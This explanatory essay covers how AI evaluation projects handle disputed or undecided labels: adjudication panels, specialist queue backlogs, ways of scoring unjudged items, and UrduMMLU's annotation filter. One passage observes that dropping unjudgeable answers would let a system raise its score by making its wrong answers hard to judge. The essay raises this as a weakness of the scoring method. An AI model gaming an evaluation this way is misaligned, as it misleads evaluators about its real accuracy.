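Fact-checkers can also be misled when they find no support for a claim. One chatbot answer said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, could cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. An annotator objected, and a fact-checker concluded that the claim was a fabrication after finding a hospital page that didn't list long-term fatigue among the common symptoms. A medical expert considered the claim correct both before and after reading the objection. A complication's absence from a list of common symptoms is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Fact-checkers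 treated a lack of evidence as a sign of an error in about 9% of their judgements, so an adjudication record should separate these cases from those in which someone found a source that contradicts the claim.

### A tiered panel with a log

Projects with many disputed items can't send each one to a panel. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026) used a panel only for the hardest cases. To test AI models on Bangla, they collected about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments from the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh and had people label each as positive, neutral or negative.

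Two of fourteen native speakers independently labelled each comment. They agreed on 78.4% of the comments, and those labels were final. The other 21.6%, about 43,000, each went to one of ten senior validators. The validators sent 3.1% of those to a panel of three, which was about 1,300 comments, or fewer than one in a hundred of all comments.

For each comment that reached a validator, Alim and colleagues recorded the two original labels, the annotators' confidence, the validator's decision and the final label. Researchers can use this log to find out which labels annotators confuse and whether validators usually side with the more confident annotator. They can't tell from these fields why a validator chose one label over the other. Recording a short reason for each decision would take time, but a few words on each of the 1,300 panel cases should be manageable.

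Two senior validators who had taken no part in adjudication later relabelled 2,000 comments without seeing the final labels, and their labels matched the final ones 94.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the process was consistent, though people who work from the same guidelines can make the same mistakes.

In the guidelines, "neutral" covered unclear comments as well as factual and mixed ones, so an annotator who couldn't work out what a comment meant could label it without passing. About 21% of the final labels are neutral, and the label doesn't show which of these comments are factual and which are just unclear. A separate "unclear" label would have identified the comments annotators couldn't understand.

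Alim and colleagues revised their guidelines during a pilot and then left them unchanged for the main stage. This kept early and late labels comparable, but it meant the team couldn't turn a later ruling on one comment into a rule for others. Most of the disagreements in the final check involved rhetorical questions and emojis, which the team had identified as difficult while writing the guidelines.

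A project can instead let rulings change the guidelines, as long as it keeps track of the versions. After deciding the blood-thinner item, the cardiologist could write a rule that an answer is wrong if it recommends apixaban to a patient with a mechanical heart valve. The manager would add the rule to the guidelines with a date and an example, then search for earlier items it affects and have someone judge those again. The schoolteacher could then apply the rule herself. Raters and specialists would also use the same definition of an error, which Cecil and Freedman's annotators and adjudicators didn't entirely do.

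### When escalations exceed specialist capacity

Suppose raters process 1,000 items a day and the project's only specialist can decide 50. The queue starts empty.

| Share of items escalated | New escalations per day | Backlog after 20 working days | Wait for an item that joins then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | No lasting backlog | Usually less than a day |
| 6% | 60 | 200 items | 4 days |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 items | 20 days |

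Even a small excess causes trouble because the backlog grows every day. At 6%, the specialist falls only ten items behind each day, but after a month of work the project has 200 undecided items.

Queues also form when capacity is sufficient on average, because escalations arrive unevenly and some take longer to decide. In the simplest textbook model, with random arrivals and random working times, a specialist who is busy a fraction *u* of the time has on average *u*/(1 − *u*) items waiting or in progress. That is 4 items at 80%, 9 at 90% and 49 at 98%. Keeping a specialist busy all the time therefore causes long delays.

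Large internet companies have the same problem when people review posts. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) used queueing theory and simulation to study Facebook's review system, which has thousands of reviewers. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), content moderation typically uses a fixed threshold to decide which posts go to human reviewers. The paper instead adds waiting time to the model that makes this decision. An evaluation project could similarly escalate fewer borderline items as the queue gets longer.

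The same paper warns that a separate queue for every type of post is wasteful and can cause congestion. Evaluation projects need some separate queues, because a cardiologist can't take over employment-law questions. But they can define each queue as broadly as the specialists' knowledge allows, so that one specialist isn't idle while a colleague in a neighbouring field has a month's backlog.

Turning specialists' rulings into guidelines also reduces the number of escalations. If 30% of the 60 daily escalations repeat a question that a specialist has already decided, a written rule would reduce them to 42, which one specialist can handle.

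### Items that nobody decides

If the project with 200 undecided items has to publish on day 20, the easiest solution is to leave them out. This raises the score if AI systems do worse on the undecided items than on the others. They probably often do, since what makes an answer hard to judge, such as a specialist subject or an ambiguous question, can also make the question hard to answer. Specialists can make the bias worse by working through the easy escalations first, which leaves the hardest items undecided.

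*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a related result on the classification of hateful and offensive posts. Three models were right on about 80% of the posts that annotators had agreed on, but on only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones. The overall accuracy of 69% to 70% did not show this gap. Annotators had disagreed about these posts rather than passed on them, so the evidence is indirect. Labels for disputed posts are also less reliable, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

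Items that are hard for people aren't always hard for AI models. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 11 indicators of difficulty across 29 models and found that human and model-based assessments can disagree. A schoolteacher might pass on a routine question about blood thinners that a model answers easily. Leaving out such items would make the model's score too low, so a project has to check whether its omissions bias the score up or down.

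### Four ways to count undecided items

Suppose a system has given 1,000 answers. Raters judged 900 of them and found 720 (80%) correct. They passed on the other 100, which are still undecided.

Suppose raters judge 900 of 1,000 answers, mark 720 of them correct, and pass on the other 100. If all 100 passed answers are wrong, the true score is 72%. If all are right, it is 82%. If specialists judge a random sample of the passed answers and find 40% correct, the best estimate is that 40 of the 100 are correct, which gives a score of 76%.

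| Method | What the project reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | 80% | Assumes that the system did equally well on the passed answers |
| Reporting separately | 80% of 900 judged answers, with 100 undecided | Readers have to work out how much the undecided answers matter |
| Bounding | Between 72% and 82% | The range may be too wide to compare systems |
| Sampling | About 76% | Needs competent specialists and a random sample |

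Dropping items can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose a second system also has 760 correct answers but writes plainly enough for raters to judge every answer. It would score 76%, while the equally accurate first system would score 80%. A system could raise its score by writing answers that raters can't judge, if those are mostly its wrong ones.

Reporting passed items separately takes no extra work, so it is worth doing even if the project also uses another method. The report is more useful if it includes the raters' reasons for passing. If 30 of the 100 passed items turn out to contain defective questions, those 30 should be removed from the total. The score would then be between 720 and 790 out of 970, or 74% to 81%, a narrower range than before.

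Bounds require no assumption about the undecided items. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators classified the kind of knowledge that each of 500 test items required, and on 23 items each chose a different category. The paper reports accuracy on the other 477 items, along with a lower bound that counts all 23 ties as errors. If accuracy on the 477 were 80%, the lower bound would be 76%. Thirteen of the ties were among the 100 items in one language, so the gap between the two figures would be much wider for that language alone.

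Sampling gives a more precise estimate at a moderate cost. If specialists judge 50 of the 100 passed answers at $9 each, the project pays $450, and the sampling error in the overall score is about one percentage point either way. Judging 25 answers costs $225, and the error is about 1.7 points. The sample has to be random, because specialists who choose which answers to judge may well choose the easy ones.

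*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of AI models that answer questions about medical images, used a sample to check an automated judge. The judge's verdict differed from a second verdict for 2,682 of about 128,600 answers to closed questions. A person settled 150 of these cases, and the researchers projected the result onto the whole set and concluded that the judge was right at least 99.82% of the time. The estimate relies on one person's decisions and assumes that both verdicts were right whenever they agreed.

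All four methods deal with missing labels but assume the existing ones are correct. If the raters accepted some fluent wrong answers among the 900 they judged, the true score could be below even the lower bound of 72%.

### UrduMMLU's instructions and counts

*UrduMMLU*, a benchmark of 26,389 multiple-choice questions in Urdu, excludes every question on which its annotators were unsure or disagreed. About half of the questions came from websites that published the answers. The rest came from Pakistani school examinations without answer keys, so people had to supply the answers.

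Seventeen annotators did this work, all fluent in Urdu and familiar with the school curriculum. Two of them answered each question independently. The instructions encouraged them to look up facts and set a target of 15 to 30 seconds per question, though accuracy was to come before speed. They were to mark a question "unsure / skip" instead of guessing on any of three grounds:

1. They couldn't find the answer within about a minute of searching.
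2. Two or more options still looked equally plausible after they had checked.
3. The question needed specialist context that they couldn't quickly acquire, such as fine points of Islamic jurisprudence or obscure regional history.

Annotators used a separate flag for defects in the question itself. They could report that it had several correct options or none, was ambiguous, was missing a picture or diagram, or was out of scope. They were supposed to add a short note to each flag. If the only problem was a typing error or a wrong subject label, they could correct it and carry on.

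This separation is better than a single skip button, but the second ground for "unsure" overlaps with the first kind of flag. When an annotator finds two options equally plausible, the question may have two right answers, or she may not know enough to choose between them. She often can't tell which, so she has to guess whether to mark the item "unsure" or flag it.

The examination questions went through the following filter:

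| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entered annotation | 17,565 | 100% |
| At least one annotator flagged the question | 1,247 | 7.1% |
| At least one annotator marked it unsure | 243 | 1.4% |
| Only one annotator submitted an annotation | 5 | Less than 0.1% |
| The annotators chose different answers | 1,611 | 9.2% |
| Both chose the same answer | 14,459 | 82.3% |

The team later removed 1,700 of the 14,459 as duplicates, leaving 12,759 in the released benchmark.

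The categories don't overlap, and the team applied them in a fixed order, starting with flags. If an annotator flagged a question and also marked it unsure, as in one of the paper's examples, it counts only as flagged. So 243 is the minimum number of questions that somebody marked unsure.

The annotators still marked questions unsure much less often than they made mistakes. If each of the 1,611 disputed questions has one right answer, at least one annotator got each one wrong without marking it unsure. The disputed questions outnumber those in the unsure category by more than six to one. Having two people answer every question revealed far more doubtful items than asking them to report their own doubts.

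### Agreement of 90% or 82%

UrduMMLU reports that its annotators agreed on 14,459 of 16,070 questions, or 89.98%. The 16,070 exclude the flagged questions, the unsure ones and five with a single annotation. The paper also reports the agreed questions as a share of all 17,565 that entered annotation, which is 82.3%, and calls this the yield.

The 90% measures how consistently two annotators answered when both were willing to answer and neither saw a defect, so it is the better guide to their reliability on such questions. But it would rise if annotators marked more of the hard questions unsure, even if they knew no more. The 82% measures how much of the material was left at the end of the process. It isn't a good measure of the annotators, because many of the flagged questions had scanning errors or malformed options that made them impossible to answer.

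With only the flagged questions and the single annotations left out, the annotators agreed on 88.6% of the remaining 16,313 questions. Most of the gap between 90% and 82% therefore comes from the flagged questions, and the unsure marks account for little more than one percentage point.

These figures don't measure how many of the agreed answers are right. If each annotator is right about 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, two annotators will agree on about 90% of questions. About one agreed answer in a thousand would be wrong, or roughly 14 of the 14,459. The true number is probably higher, because two annotators who search for the same fact may find the same wrong page.

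Strict filtering is a reasonable choice for an answer key. UrduMMLU tested 30 models, so one wrong answer in the key could produce 30 wrong marks under each version of the prompt. Leaving out a good question does much less harm, since the benchmark has more than 26,000 others. But when raters judge a system's answers, the aim is usually to find out how good all of its answers are, so the project can't replace an awkward one with an easier one.

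The filter changes what the score means. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with 90.2% under the English prompt. If the team had kept the 1,854 disputed and unsure questions and somebody had found the right answers, Gemini's score would be between about 84% and 91%, ignoring duplicates. The 90.2% is a sound result for questions on which two educated Urdu speakers can agree after a short search, but it may be too high for school examination questions in general.

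The loss is more serious for specialist topics. The instructions mention Islamic jurisprudence and regional history as reasons to mark a question unsure, yet both are part of the local knowledge the benchmark was built to test. Many models score 25 to 40 points lower on the Urdu-centred humanities than on science and mathematics, so leaving out the hardest humanities questions could hide part of that gap. The team had 8,946 spare questions in science and social science, which it had withheld from annotation to balance the subjects, but it had no such reserve in the humanities.

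A project in this position could use the strict filter for most subjects and send only the unsure questions to specialists. At $9 each, all 243 would cost about $2,200. If no specialist was available, the project could publish these questions as a separate set without an answer key, much as Zhai and colleagues kept a separate set of 689 uncertain questions from Humanity's Last Exam.
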